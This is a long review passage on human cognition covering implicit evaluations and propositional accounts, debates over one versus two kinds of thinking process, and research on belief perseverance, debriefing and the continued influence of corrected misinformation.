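De Houwer, Mandelbaum and others argue that automatic evaluations themselves depend on propositions. A person who sees a flower might automatically recall the proposition that flowers are good. On this account, people who see a stranger's face alongside pleasant pictures notice that the two occur together, and may infer that the stranger is good too, rather than simply forming a link between them.

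If the pairings matter because of what people infer from them, describing the pairings should also change people's evaluations. In a 2006 experiment, De Houwer told people that names of one invented group, the Niffites, would always come before positive pictures, and names of another, the Luupites, before negative ones. People automatically preferred the Niffites before seeing any pairings. In 2017, Kurdi and Banaji found that such instructions changed automatic evaluations more than the pairings did. Adding the pairings to the instructions made no further difference, which would be surprising if each pairing strengthened a link.

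These results don't rule out associations, because reading about Niffites and positive pictures might itself create an association between the two. Gawronski and Bodenhausen also point out that even if words can change some automatic evaluations through propositions, others may come from associations alone.

The propositional account can also explain why automatic and considered evaluations differ. In a study by Van Dessel and others, people learned that one group was peaceful and the other violent, and that in a later task they would approach one group's names and avoid the other's. The task instruction changed people's automatic evaluations but not their stated ones. De Houwer and colleagues suggest that when people have time, they set aside the less relevant information. A mismatch between the two kinds of evaluation therefore does not by itself show that the automatic one is an association.

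Tests of automatic evaluation can also be hard to interpret if they leave out how ideas are related. In some studies, depressed people linked themselves with "good" at least as strongly as other people did. That seems odd if the link means "I am good", but not if it means "I want to be good". Heider and others designed a test that distinguished statements such as "I am thin" from statements such as "I want to be thin". People who were satisfied with their bodies and people who were dissatisfied differed in their responses to the first kind of statement but not the second. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* warns that long-standing problems of theory and method make it hard to know what such tests measure.

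Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, extend the propositional view from likes and dislikes to belief in general. They cite Gilbert's experiments on crime reports as evidence that people reason from claims they have automatically accepted. Distracted people in those experiments recommended longer prison terms, but a mere association between the defendant and something unpleasant might also have led them to do so.

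Intuitions could be propositions and still resist argument. Porot and Mandelbaum argue that people readily revise most beliefs, such as the belief that the Amazon is the world's longest river, but defend those central to their self-image. If so, an intuition's resistance to argument is not good evidence that it is an association.

### Changing automatic evaluations with words

Early theories implied that automatic evaluations form slowly and change slowly. According to *Hooked on a feeling*, a study of anti-smoking messages, researchers later came to think that these evaluations form quickly but still change slowly. Rydell and others gave people 100 statements about a man named Bob that made him seem consistently good or bad, then up to 100 statements suggesting the opposite. People's stated opinions changed readily, while their automatic evaluations shifted gradually as the number of new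 statements grew.

In a 2006 experiment, Rydell and others briefly flashed a word such as "love" before each description of Bob's behaviour. The words were pleasant when the descriptions made Bob look bad and unpleasant when they made him look good. People's stated opinions of Bob reflected the descriptions, but their automatic evaluations reflected the flashed words, which seemed to be clear evidence for two separate kinds of learning. In 2018, Heycke and others repeated the procedure as closely as they could, but both the stated opinions and the automatic evaluations reflected the descriptions.

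Mann, Kurdi and Banaji (2019), in *How effectively can implicit evaluations be updated?*, tested whether words could undo the effect of an unpleasant experience. People saw one man's face ten times, each time with a recording of a scream, and another man's face ten times in silence. In the first experiment, with 743 people in the analysis, some then read that the first man had run into a burning house and saved a baby. Others read about his bus journeys or about otters. In the second experiment, 474 people read that he had devoted his career to helping either victims of violence or mistreated animals.

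The table shows average scores on the Implicit Association Test. Each score is a difference in response time, adjusted for how much the person's times varied. A negative score means people automatically preferred the other man.

| What people read | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| He saved a baby | −0.18 | 0.04 |
| Bus journeys or otters | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| He had an admirable career | −0.23 | 0.05 |

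A few sentences removed the preference for the other man. Part of the change came from taking the test twice, since scores also rose by 0.10 among people who read about buses or otters. The story about the baby raised scores by about another 0.12.

These results contradict theories in which only repeated experience can change an automatic evaluation formed by pairings. They are less of a problem for Gawronski and Bodenhausen, because learning that a man is a hero gives people something new to affirm. The final scores were also close to zero, so people hardly preferred the hero to a stranger they knew nothing about. A lingering negative link and a new positive belief might have cancelled each other out. To check this, researchers would need to measure how people who never heard the screams evaluate the hero.

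The second experiment also varied whether the new information explained the screams. Some people learned that the man appeared with screams because he counselled victims of violence. Others learned that he was a vet who rescued animals, which did not explain the screams. Automatic evaluations improved about equally in both groups.

Explanations mattered more when people's first impressions came from descriptions of behaviour. In *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*, Mann and Ferguson (2015) had people read about a man who broke into his neighbours' homes. Learning that he did it to save children from a fire reversed their automatic evaluations, while learning that he had once saved a baby from a train did not. According to *Can We Undo Our First Impressions*, a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, change was considerably weaker among people who did not report reinterpreting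 what they had learned. Mann and colleagues suggest that people give less weight to hearing a scream alongside a face than to reading that someone broke into a house. If so, a good deed would be enough to outweigh the screams, but people would need a reason to see the break-in differently.

People's evaluation of someone can reverse while their other reactions to that person persist. In two experiments in *Reinterpreting Negative Behaviors* (Korkmaz and Ferguson, 2022), people learned that someone had done harm to save another person. Their automatic evaluations of the person who did the harm became positive, but they still associated that person with threat. In *When does the forgetting of trait-implying behaviors affect subsequent person impressions?*, people told to forget what someone had done became less likely to expect similar behaviour, although the instruction did not weaken the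 trait inference they had automatically drawn from it.

### Instructions that fail, and changes that last

Other verbal information has had little effect on automatic evaluations. In their fourth experiment, Mann and colleagues asked people to suppose that the pairings had been different, but this did not change their automatic evaluations. Hu, Gawronski and Balas paired images with pleasant or unpleasant pictures ten times, then either reversed the pairings or only told people that they would be reversed. Ten reversed pairings changed both automatic and stated evaluations, while the announcement changed only stated ones. Kurdi and Banaji told people that a computer had generated the pairings at random. This influenced automatic evaluations only when people heard it before seeing the pairings, rather than after.

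Some of these failures are easy to reconcile with the propositional account. Being asked to suppose something is not evidence that it is true, and an announcement about future pictures reveals less about a person than an act of heroism does. An experiment by Gregg, Seibt and Banaji is harder to reconcile with it. The researchers told participants that, because of a computer malfunction, the information they had learned earlier was baseless. Participants changed their stated evaluations, but their automatic ones stayed much the same.

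Gawronski and Bodenhausen's distinction between rejecting and affirming fits this result well, because a malfunction removes the reason for an evaluation without supplying a new one. De Houwer and colleagues can explain the result by saying that people automatically recalled the original proposition even though they no longer believed it. But such an intuition would be about as hard to change by argument as an association.

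Immediately after learning, instructions about pairings have more influence than actual pairings, but Kurdi and Banaji found that this had reversed after 15 minutes. This may be because people remember a conclusion better when they have worked it out themselves. Mann and colleagues found in their third experiment that learning about a man's good behaviour still had an effect a day later. Their experiments don't show whether the effect would last for weeks, or persist if people heard more screams.

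No experiment has yet settled whether automatic evaluations depend on propositions alone. In 2019 Heycke and Gawronski asked people to choose quickly among invented drugs that either caused or prevented the health conditions shown with them. They used a statistical model to separate the effect of whether a drug caused or prevented a condition from the effect of merely seeing the two together. Both influenced people's choices, but across five experiments the results did not consistently match either theory's predictions. De Houwer and colleagues concede that some version of either theory could probably accommodate almost any finding.

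## Whether there are two kinds of process or one

If intuitions are propositions, as De Houwer and others argue, then intuition and deliberation both work with propositions, and there is one less reason to separate them. Some psychologists go further and argue that there is only one kind of thinking, which people can do with more or less time and effort. They accept that 10 cents comes to mind at once and that algebra takes work, but see this as a difference of degree. The dispute is over whether deliberation differs from intuition only in degree, as a brisk walk differs from a stroll, or in kind, as running differs from walking.

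### Features that come apart

In two articles from 2018, David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued against the idea that mental processes fall into two clusters. They considered whether a process is conscious, intentional, controllable and efficient (that is, it takes little mental effort). A skilled typist, for instance, types a word intentionally but with almost no effort. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue that nobody has shown that these features tend to occur together, and that there are good reasons to think they don't. If they don't, knowing that a process is unconscious doesn't help predict whether it takes effort.

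Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Thompson repeated Evans and Stanovich's earlier reply that a dual-process theory needs only one defining feature, such as the use of working memory. On this view, critics don't refute the theory by showing that other features usually found with the defining one are sometimes missing.

Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a defining feature has no predictive value if it correlates with no other features. They also quoted four of the five theorists describing intuition as fast and undemanding or deliberation as slow and effortful.

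The first of these points is too strong. A definition based on working memory predicts that a memory task will disrupt some kinds of thinking but not others, whether or not those kinds also differ in speed or consciousness. The second point is more serious, because much of the evidence depends on the accompanying features. An experimenter who uses a deadline to prevent deliberation, for example, assumes that deliberation is slow. But according to *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, which describes a model for telling intuition from analysis, response times seem to have limited validity as a sign of which process a person used.

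Other critics argue that because effort and speed vary continuously, any line between two kinds of thinking would be arbitrary. Evans and Stanovich reply that these critics confuse types of thinking with modes. Modes are ways of deliberating, and they range continuously from careful to casual. But all of them use working memory, so even casual deliberation is not intuition. This position is coherent, but it makes the theory harder to test, because theorists can attribute any gradual difference to modes.

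### The same rule, fast or slow

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, argue for a single process. They claim that people make all judgments by applying rules of the form "if these cues, then this judgment", and that people can use the same rule with or without thinking about it.

Their clearest example is the gaze heuristic. A fielder can catch a high ball by watching it and adjusting his running speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. Most fielders do this without knowing it. Sailors learn the same rule deliberately to avoid collisions. If another boat stays at a constant angle, they should turn. Similarly, people who recognise only one of two names often assume without reflection that it belongs to the better or bigger thing. People can also use this rule deliberately to predict tennis matches, and in tests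 at Wimbledon it did at least as well as the official rankings.

Practice can also turn deliberate rules into intuitive ones, as when a pianist stops having to think about the notes. But the pianist may now be using a different process rather than a faster version of the same one. A child who adds 3 and 4 by counting on her fingers, and later remembers that the answer is 7, has replaced one process with another that gives the same result. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer themselves cite research in which experienced golfers did worse when they paid attention to their swing, while novices became more accurate. This would be odd if the experts were doing what the novices did, only more quickly.

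Evans and Stanovich object that the term "rule" is too broad to support this argument. Any process that a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so finding rules in both intuition and deliberation doesn't show whether they come from the same mechanism. That seems right, but Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also propose an account of how people choose between rules. Some rules are harder to recall and apply than others. People with little attention or motivation use the easy ones, while people with more can consider both kinds and choose whichever seems more likely to work.

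The single-process account explains results that looked like good evidence for two processes. Under cognitive load, people judge syllogisms less accurately and show more belief bias, instead of just guessing. This would happen if judging a conclusion by its believability were an easy rule and checking whether it follows from the premises were a hard one, since load would make people fall back on the easy rule. A difference in difficulty could therefore produce the result without two kinds of process.

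Evans and Stanovich anticipated this reply and found it implausible, given other evidence. Brain imaging shows activity in different regions when people answer by logic and when they answer by belief. The neuroscientist Matthew Lieberman argues that if there were only one mechanism, harder thinking should increase activity in the same regions. However, recalling facts about cigarettes and keeping track of premises might involve different regions even if both used one kind of process. Mega, Gigerenzer and Volz (2015), in *Do Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Rely On Two Distinct Neural Systems?*, also report neural evidence against the dual-system view, based on judgments of faces.

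Evans and Stanovich add that people can usually explain how they reached a correct answer, but never give a bias as their reason for a wrong one. This claim fits belief bias better than it fits the bat-and-ball problem, where many people could explain how they arrived at the wrong answer of 10 cents.

### A network that settles on an answer

In 2008, the psychologists Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch proposed a more precise account, the parallel constraint satisfaction model. It describes a decision as a network of connected ideas that settles into the most coherent interpretation of the evidence.

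In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) used problems like this one, in which people choose the better of two stocks. Four experts have each given each stock a good (+) or bad (−) forecast.

| Expert | Correct in the past | Stock A | Stock B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | + | + |
| 2 | 87% | + | − |
| 3 | 76% | − | + |
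| 4 | 60% | + | − |

The network has a node for each expert and each stock. A good forecast creates a positive link between the expert and the stock, and a bad one creates a negative link. The two stocks inhibit each other, since only one can be the better choice. A constant source also activates each expert according to their record. If an expert has been right a proportion v of the time, the strength of this link is

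(v − 0.5)ᴾ

Subtracting 0.5 means an expert who does no better than a coin toss has no influence. P measures how sensitive a person is to differences between the experts' records.

The nodes then influence one another in repeated rounds. In each round, a node with activation a receives an input n, which is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the strength of the link. A common rule for updating the node is

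new a = 0.95a + n(1 − a) if n is positive
new a = 0.95a + n(1 + a) if n is negative

In each round, the node loses a twentieth of its activation and moves towards 1 or −1 depending on its input. When the activations stop changing, the person chooses the stock with the more active node. The number of rounds predicts how long the choice takes, and the final difference in activation between the stocks predicts how confident the person feels.

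Suppose P is 1.9, the links between experts and stocks have a strength of 0.01 or −0.01, and the link between the stocks has a strength of −0.2. Stock A then ends at 0.77 and stock B at −0.75, and the experts' activations also change.

| Expert | Activation based on record alone | Activation after the network settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

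Activation flows both ways between the stocks and the experts, so as stock A pulls ahead, it strengthens the experts who favour it and weakens Expert 3, who doesn't. A model that simply added up the evidence would not do this. The effect also matches findings that people re-evaluate evidence to fit the answer they are leaning towards.

In this theory, people start to deliberate when the network is less coherent than they think the situation requires. Deliberation changes what goes into the settling process rather than replacing it. Suppose a hurried person misreads Expert 2 as favouring stock B, so the network settles on B. If the person then checks the table and corrects the mistake, the same process will settle on A.

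A defender of two processes could reply that the checking is itself a second process. Glöckner partly agrees, and calls the theory an "integrated" dual-process model, in which people combine information in the same way whether or not they deliberate. The theory therefore rules out a separate, deliberate way of weighing evidence, but not a separate ability to notice and correct mistakes.

### Testing the network

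Forst and Glöckner gave 128 people 60 such problems online. They told some to decide spontaneously and as quickly as possible, and others to take their time and decide consciously. They compared two versions of the network, one with P fixed and one fitted to each person, with three step-by-step rules. The rules were to follow the best expert who favours one stock over the other, to count the good forecasts for each stock, or to add them up after weighting each by the expert's record.

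Most of these methods usually lead to the same stock, so the researchers also used decision times and confidence to tell them apart. Someone who adds up weighted forecasts should take equally long over every problem, because each has eight forecasts, but the network settles faster when the experts agree.

| | Told to decide intuitively | Told to deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 67 | 61 |
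| Average time per choice | 5.6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| Choices that agreed with Bayes's rule | 87% | 91% |
| Choices that agreed with the fitted network | 91% | 95% |

One of the two networks best explained the behaviour of 59 per cent of people, weighted addition that of 28 per cent, and the simpler rules that of 13 per cent. These proportions did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.29). The network predicted choices, decision times and confidence better in the second group than in the first. It should have fitted the second group worse if deliberation meant switching to step-by-step calculation.

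The result is a problem for theories in which people deliberate by applying rules one step at a time, but it has limits. With about 60 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest shift in strategy. The network's predictions correlated only 0.25 with individuals' decision times, and weighted addition predicted confidence slightly better than the network did (0.35 against 0.33). The "intuitive" group also had no deadline or memory task, so its members could deliberate for several seconds. In Evans and Stanovich's terms, the instructions may have changed people's mode of thinking but not its type.

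An earlier eye-tracking study by Horstmann and others suggests that there is a different way of combining evidence. People told to deliberate mostly double-checked the information, and their eyes rested on each item about as briefly as those of people told to be intuitive. But people told to calculate weighted sums looked at items for much longer. It seems that people can do the arithmetic but don't when they are only told to think carefully.

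Glöckner and Jekel studied people's own tendency to reflect, without telling them how to decide. They reanalysed 61,604 choices by 249 people, each of whom had worked through 250 of the stock problems and taken a seven-item version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. People who scored higher on the test made more choices that agreed with Bayes's rule (r = 0.32), but the correlation fell by more than half and was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for intelligence and other differences between people.

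The network's predictions matched 84 per cent of choices among people who scored 0 on the test and 91 per cent among those who scored 7. People with low scores did not rely more on simple rules; if anything, their choices matched those rules less often too. This suggests that they chose less consistently rather than using a different strategy.

The study also counts against a rival single-process account, in which people accumulate evidence until they reach a threshold and deliberation raises that threshold. If this were right, more reflective people should take longer and feel more confident, but reflectiveness was almost uncorrelated with time taken (r = −0.03) and confidence (r = 0.03). However, the analyses of strategy were exploratory, and the researchers warn against generalising to other tasks.

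Both studies used problems that may not need a second process. All the information was on the screen, and participants did not have to resist a tempting wrong answer or suppose something they believed to be false. Evans and Stanovich treat supposing as a defining ability of deliberation, so neither study tests the strongest claim of their theory.

### Deliberation as a virtual system

On an intermediate view, deliberation is a different activity from intuition but uses the same machinery. A person who can't divide 952 by 7 at a glance can write the numbers down and ask how many sevens there are in 9. The answer, 1, comes to mind immediately, with 2 left over. Putting the 2 in front of the 5 makes 25, which contains three sevens with 4 left over. Putting the 4 in front of the final 2 makes 42, which contains six sevens, so the answer is 136. Each step requires only intuition and a learned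 habit of what to do next.

On this view, all deliberation works roughly this way. People break a problem into pieces that intuition can solve, usually with inner speech or mental images instead of pencil and paper. Each intuition produces a new sentence or image, which prompts the next. Deliberation is then a virtual system, just as a program can make one computer behave like another without new hardware.

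This would explain why deliberation is slow and uses working memory, since people have to keep the words or images in mind between steps. It would also explain why they can often report how they reached an answer. Supposition is harder to explain this way, because a person who supposes that no highly trained dogs are vicious must keep that thought separate from their beliefs, and it is not obvious which sequence of ordinary intuitions would do this.

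The virtual system also shows why counting processes can be misleading, since there is only one kind of basic operation but two ways of organising those operations.

De Neys argues that his proposals don't depend on whether there are one or two kinds of process, because single-process and dual-process theorists both have to explain how intuition and deliberation interact. The network model supports this. In that model, deliberation starts when coherence falls below a threshold, much as it starts in his when uncertainty rises above one. But the number of processes does affect what deliberation can achieve. If deliberation only corrects the inputs to a process that favours coherence, a person with the right inputs will still tend to reinterpret evidence to fit the emerging answer. A separate process might let them weigh each piece of evidence independently.

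### Telling a difference of kind from one of degree

If intuition and deliberation differ only in degree, a single quantity should be enough to describe the change from one to the other. Psychologists can test this with state-trace analysis, which compares two measures across many conditions. Suppose that people judge arguments only by how strong they seem, and that the stronger an argument seems, the more likely people are to call it valid and to find its conclusion believable. If they call one argument valid more often than another, they can't find its conclusion less believable. A reliable reversal would show that at least two quantities are involved.

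Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, looked for reversals in two experiments, with 202 and 130 students. The students judged whether some conclusions followed logically and whether others were believable, before and after a lesson in logic. Some of the arguments were invalid but looked valid because the same phrases appeared in the premises and the conclusion:

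If the tumour disappears, then the cancer is cured.
The cancer is cured.
Therefore, the tumour disappeared.

Before the lesson in the second experiment, students accepted invalid arguments with matching phrases as logical more often than invalid arguments without them, by an estimated 93 percentage points. The lesson reduced this gap to 21 points, but matching phrases influenced judgments of believability about as much as before. In both experiments, an exploratory state-trace analysis rejected the hypothesis that a single quantity explained judgments of both logic and believability (p < 0.001).

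This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a difference in kind, but it falls short because the students were answering two different questions. A single process could produce the reversals by giving more weight to logic when the question is about logic and to plausibility when it is about belief. Ghasemi and colleagues conclude only that distinct processes may be involved. They also report that when Stephens and others applied the same analysis to many earlier findings that seemed to require two processes, one quantity was enough to explain them.

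The pattern of people's mistakes could provide another test, an idea that *Precise/not precise (PNP)* develops from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Someone who calculates should usually get a sum exactly right but occasionally get it badly wrong, for example by misplacing a decimal point. Someone who estimates should rarely be exactly right or very far off. More time might make people's estimates more accurate, but a sudden cluster of exact answers would suggest that they had started to calculate. The test works only for questions with numerical answers, so it can't show how people judge a headline or an argument.

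A better test would ask everyone the same question, restrict deliberation for only some of them, and use problems that require supposition, such as the argument about police dogs. Neither the 2026 studies nor the experiments on logic training do all three. If no single model could fit both groups by changing only its inputs and settings, that would be good evidence for two kinds of process. If the network could predict both groups' answers, response times and confidence, there would be little reason to propose a second way of weighing evidence.

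## What remains of a belief after its evidence is withdrawn

People who learn that all the evidence for a belief was made up should return to what they thought before, but they often go only part of the way back, even when they accept that the evidence was false. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. It also matters to them in practice, because they deceive participants in many of their experiments and hope to undo the effects by explaining the deception in a debriefing.

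### Real and fake suicide notes

The classic demonstration is *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975). Its two experiments involved 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell authentic suicide notes from fake ones, believing this tested their sensitivity to other people. The experimenters then told them they had done well or badly. In the debriefing, they admitted that they had chosen this feedback at random beforehand.

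*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports that the participants understood and accepted the debriefing. Even so, those who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those who had been told they did badly. In the second experiment, observers who watched the feedback and overheard the debriefing also held on to their opinions of the participants. Pride can't be the whole explanation, because the observers' own abilities were not in question.

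The effect generally disappeared when Ross and colleagues also explained during the debriefing that first impressions tend to outlast the evidence for them. The explanation may have helped people correct themselves, or shown them which answers the experimenters hoped to see.

False feedback can also affect people's feelings after they learn that it was false. In experiments by Miketta, people who received false negative feedback reported lower well-being and interpreted others' behaviour as more hostile. Debriefing did not undo these effects, which lasted a day or longer.

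### Explaining a fact that turns out to be false

Anderson and colleagues suspected that beliefs persist because people explain them. Someone who has worked out why a claim would be true still has that explanation after the evidence is withdrawn.

To test this, they had Stanford students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including each one's answers on a test of willingness to take risks. For half the students, the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and for the other half he preferred cautious ones. Some students then explained in writing the relationship they had found. In the debriefing, students learned that the researchers had made up the cases, had given other students the opposite ones, and did not know the true relationship.

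The researchers then asked what the students personally believed. In the second experiment, some students had not yet been told that the cases were false. Those who had read about a successful risk-taker expected good firefighters to make risky choices more often than bad ones, by 54 percentage points. Those who had read about a successful cautious man expected good firefighters to make risky choices less often, by 57 points, so the two groups were 111 points apart. Among students who had been told the cases were false and had not written an explanation, the differences were 39.5 points in the first group and 14 points in the second, in the same directions as before. That left a gap of 53.5 points, or 48 per cent of the original.

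The same calculation for all three measures of belief gives these results.

| Share of the original gap that survived | No written explanation | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices expected of good and bad firefighters | 48% | 67% |
| Predictions about four new trainees | 15% | 73% |
| Answers expected on new test questions | 45% | 84% |

These percentages are rough, because each condition had only ten students, and the 15 per cent is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Every student who wrote an explanation was then debriefed, so the comparison cannot show whether writing it strengthened the belief before the debriefing or protected it afterwards. In the first experiment, though, all the students who read the cases wrote explanations, whether or not they were debriefed, and between 57 and 71 per cent of the gap remained after debriefing.

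The students could describe the debriefing accurately, and none voiced suspicion of it. But they felt that the relationship they had read about was the true one, whatever the status of the two cases. One student who had read about the successful risk-taker warned the researchers that their experiment would fail, because nobody would believe the opposite.

Anderson and colleagues did not call every such student irrational. An invented story about a reckless firefighter may remind a reader of a real danger, which is still a good reason to value caution after the reader learns that the story was invented. But the researchers had assigned the stories at random, and students who read opposite stories ended up with opposite beliefs. The true relationship can't be both more positive and more negative than students would otherwise have thought. The students knew that others had read the opposite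 story, so they had grounds to discount any reasons their own story had brought to mind.

One way to reduce belief perseverance is to consider the opposite. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* cites several studies in which people who wrote causal explanations for an alternative claim showed less perseverance. The firefighter cases suggest why this might work. It is as easy to explain why firefighters need courage to save lives as why they need to avoid foolish risks. People who have written only one of these explanations may take its plausibility as evidence, but writing both lets them see that neither proves much.

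### The warehouse fire

Corrections in the news usually arrive while people are still trying to understand an event. Psychologists study how people respond to such corrections by using a fictional report, commonly one about a warehouse fire. They call the lasting effect of a corrected claim the continued influence effect.

Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages about the fire. Most of them read in the fifth message that a closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. In a later message, a police investigator said the closet had been empty. This correction came either immediately, as the sixth message, or later, as the twelfth. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

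After ten minutes on an unrelated task, students answered questions about the facts and then questions that required inference, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. Students who had read the correction mentioned the paint and gas significantly more often than the control group. They also gave more answers that implied negligence and fewer that drew on other features of the warehouse, such as its stock of stationery. A more direct correction, which said there had been no paint or gas in the closet, seemed to help a little, but the difference was not statistically significant.

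*Does explaining the origins of misinformation* summarises the usual finding that people rely less on a corrected claim than on an uncorrected one, but often more than if they had never heard it.

A correction can work better when it includes another explanation of the event. In a version of the story that Johnson and Seifert used in 1994, some people learned that the closet was empty and that the fire was probably arson. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated that experiment online with 78 Americans. The correction clearly reduced mentions of paint and gas, whether or not it included the arson explanation. It was unclear whether that explanation added anything. The results were about 2.8 times as likely if it made no difference as if it did, which is weak evidence that it made none, and only 21 people received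 the correction alone. Earlier experiments more often found that an alternative explanation helped, but they seldom found that it completely removed the influence of the withdrawn claim.

Warnings have a similar partial effect. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who first read a detailed account of the continued influence effect relied less on the retracted claim but still relied on it somewhat.

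Meta-analyses give very different estimates of how much of a belief remains on average. In 2017 Chan and others estimated that people who had read a falsehood and its correction still leaned towards the falsehood 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations more than people who had read neither. In 2020 Walter and Tukachinsky put the remaining effect at a correlation of only 0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations. The average evidently depends on which experiments the researchers include and how those experiments measured belief, so neither figure reliably predicts how well a particular correction will work.

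### Why a correction falls short

One explanation is that people retrieve the false claim but not its correction. In this view, as *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes it, the two memories compete, and the claim has influence whenever it is retrieved instead of the correction. The claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort, much as a statement can feel familiar to someone who has forgotten its source. As this account predicts, the continued influence effect is stronger when the claim is more familiar and when people remember the correction less well.

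People go on using a claim even when they remember the correction. This account could still explain why, because researchers usually test memory by asking about the correction directly. Someone who can answer that question may still not think of the correction when explaining why the fire was so fierce.

A second view is that people keep relying on a withdrawn claim because their understanding of the event depends on it. They build a mental account of what happened, and removing the paint and gas leaves the fire without a cause. People may prefer a partly false account to an incomplete one. This would explain why offering another cause, such as arson, can help correct the belief, and why claims central to the cause of an event are harder to correct than incidental ones.

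It would also help explain why corrected accusations sometimes have no lasting effect on what people think of the accused. *Did he or didn't he?* describes mixed results on impressions of people, and suggests that a retracted claim continues to influence impressions only when it fits with other information about the person. In many such experiments, people read a list of unrelated actions, so removing one doesn't leave a story incomplete. In *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*, people who learned that an accused scientist had been cleared had about as high an opinion of the scientist as people who had never read the accusation.

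Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested the two views against each other with 435 people. Participants read a report that first blamed a company's dumping of toxic chemicals for the closure of a waterworks, then retracted the charge. The charge and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned the source just before reading each statement, and others learned it afterwards, but well before the final questions.

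Hey and colleagues tested whether a source's credibility matters when people learn of it late. It should if people judge by whatever they retrieve at the end, but not if they judge by the account they built while reading. The results favoured the second prediction. When people knew the sources beforehand, a credible accuser made the charge more persistent and a credible retraction weakened it, while late disclosure made no difference. The researchers also questioned people about the event immediately after the retraction. Those answers accounted for all of the effect of the accuser's credibility, but only part of the effect of the retractor's.

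This is the most direct evidence so far that people fail to update their account of an event, but it does not rule out failures of memory. People who learned late that a source was a blogger may never have thought to use that fact. The researchers' questions during the story also encouraged people to build a coherent account, which they might not do when skimming the news. The updating theory alone could not explain some unexpected results.

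A third possibility is that people correct the claim itself but not the further beliefs they drew from it. A reader who concluded from the gas cylinders that the warehouse owner is careless may later accept that there were no cylinders but still think the owner is careless. Gilbert and Osborne found something like this in impressions of people. Participants who had been too busy to consider a person's circumstances could sometimes correct their first impression later, but they did not correct the inferences they had drawn from it in the meantime.

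Johnson and Seifert tested whether such leftover inferences are necessary for the effect. Students who read the correction immediately had almost no time to infer anything from the paint and gas, yet they relied on the paint and gas about as much as students who read the correction six messages later. They must have made at least some of their inferences after the correction. But each group had roughly 21 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit of correcting early, and leftover inferences may still add to the effect. They plausibly did for the students who had explained why bold firefighters succeed, since those students came up with their explanations before the debriefing.

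### Debriefings that worked

The strongest evidence against lasting belief in withdrawn claims comes from studies of fake news. In May 2020, Irish readers of a news website saw two of four invented stories about COVID-19, mixed in with several true stories. One invented story linked the designers of a contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, a firm notorious for its use of personal data. In a debriefing, the researchers then showed readers the same two stories again, told them they had made the stories up, gave the facts, and explained how easily false memories form. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, questioned 1,547 of these readers a week later about all four invented stories.

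People first rated the truth of the invented stories at 28.9 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. A week later, they rated the stories corrected in the debriefing at 18.9 and invented stories they had not seen before at 22.1. They believed the corrected stories less than the new ones, which is the reverse of continued influence. Reading a story about vaccine side effects and then having it corrected had no detectable effect on whether people intended to be vaccinated.

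Memory was more persistent than belief. A week later, 7.1 per cent of those who had already seen the vaccine story claimed to remember the event from somewhere other than the study, compared with 2.1 per cent of those who had not. When asked about memory and belief separately, most people who still remembered a story said they no longer believed it. Even after a second debriefing, 22 per cent of people said they believed the contact-tracing story, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for the other stories.

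Greene and Murphy debriefed every participant because they did not want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic, so they can't say how much belief would have faded without a debriefing. Only about four in ten of the original participants completed the follow-up. Those who did knew it came from the researchers who had fooled them before, which would make most people wary. Three of the four stories had initially convinced fewer than 10 per cent of people.

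Debriefing can also undo more personal beliefs. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers led 52 per cent of participants to believe that an event had happened to them when it had not. After the debriefing, 6.8 per cent still believed it. Three days later, 8 per cent of those who replied still believed it.

How well a debriefing works depends on what it contains. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) showed people a video, misinformed some of them about it, and interviewed them about a week later. In the first study, some of the 373 participants still endorsed the false details after a typical debriefing. In a second study of 439 people, a debriefing that named and described the false details eliminated their effect. This fits the 1975 result that explaining perseverance worked better than only admitting the deception.

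The successful debriefings also took place under easier conditions than a correction about a fire. A reader who gives up the story about the app designers is left with no unexplained event, and the researchers who wrote the story are the best possible authority on whether it is false.

### Whether corrections backfire

A correction can reduce a false belief without eliminating it. Some researchers feared that a correction could instead strengthen the belief. In a well-known 2010 experiment, Nyhan and Reifler found that conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction became more likely to think that Iraq had possessed them. *Vaccination against misinformation* mentions that such increases can happen in some cases, but also cites studies that contradict this.

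Larger tests have rarely reproduced the effect. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues, many of them sharply partisan, with more than 10,100 people and found none that reliably strengthened the false belief.

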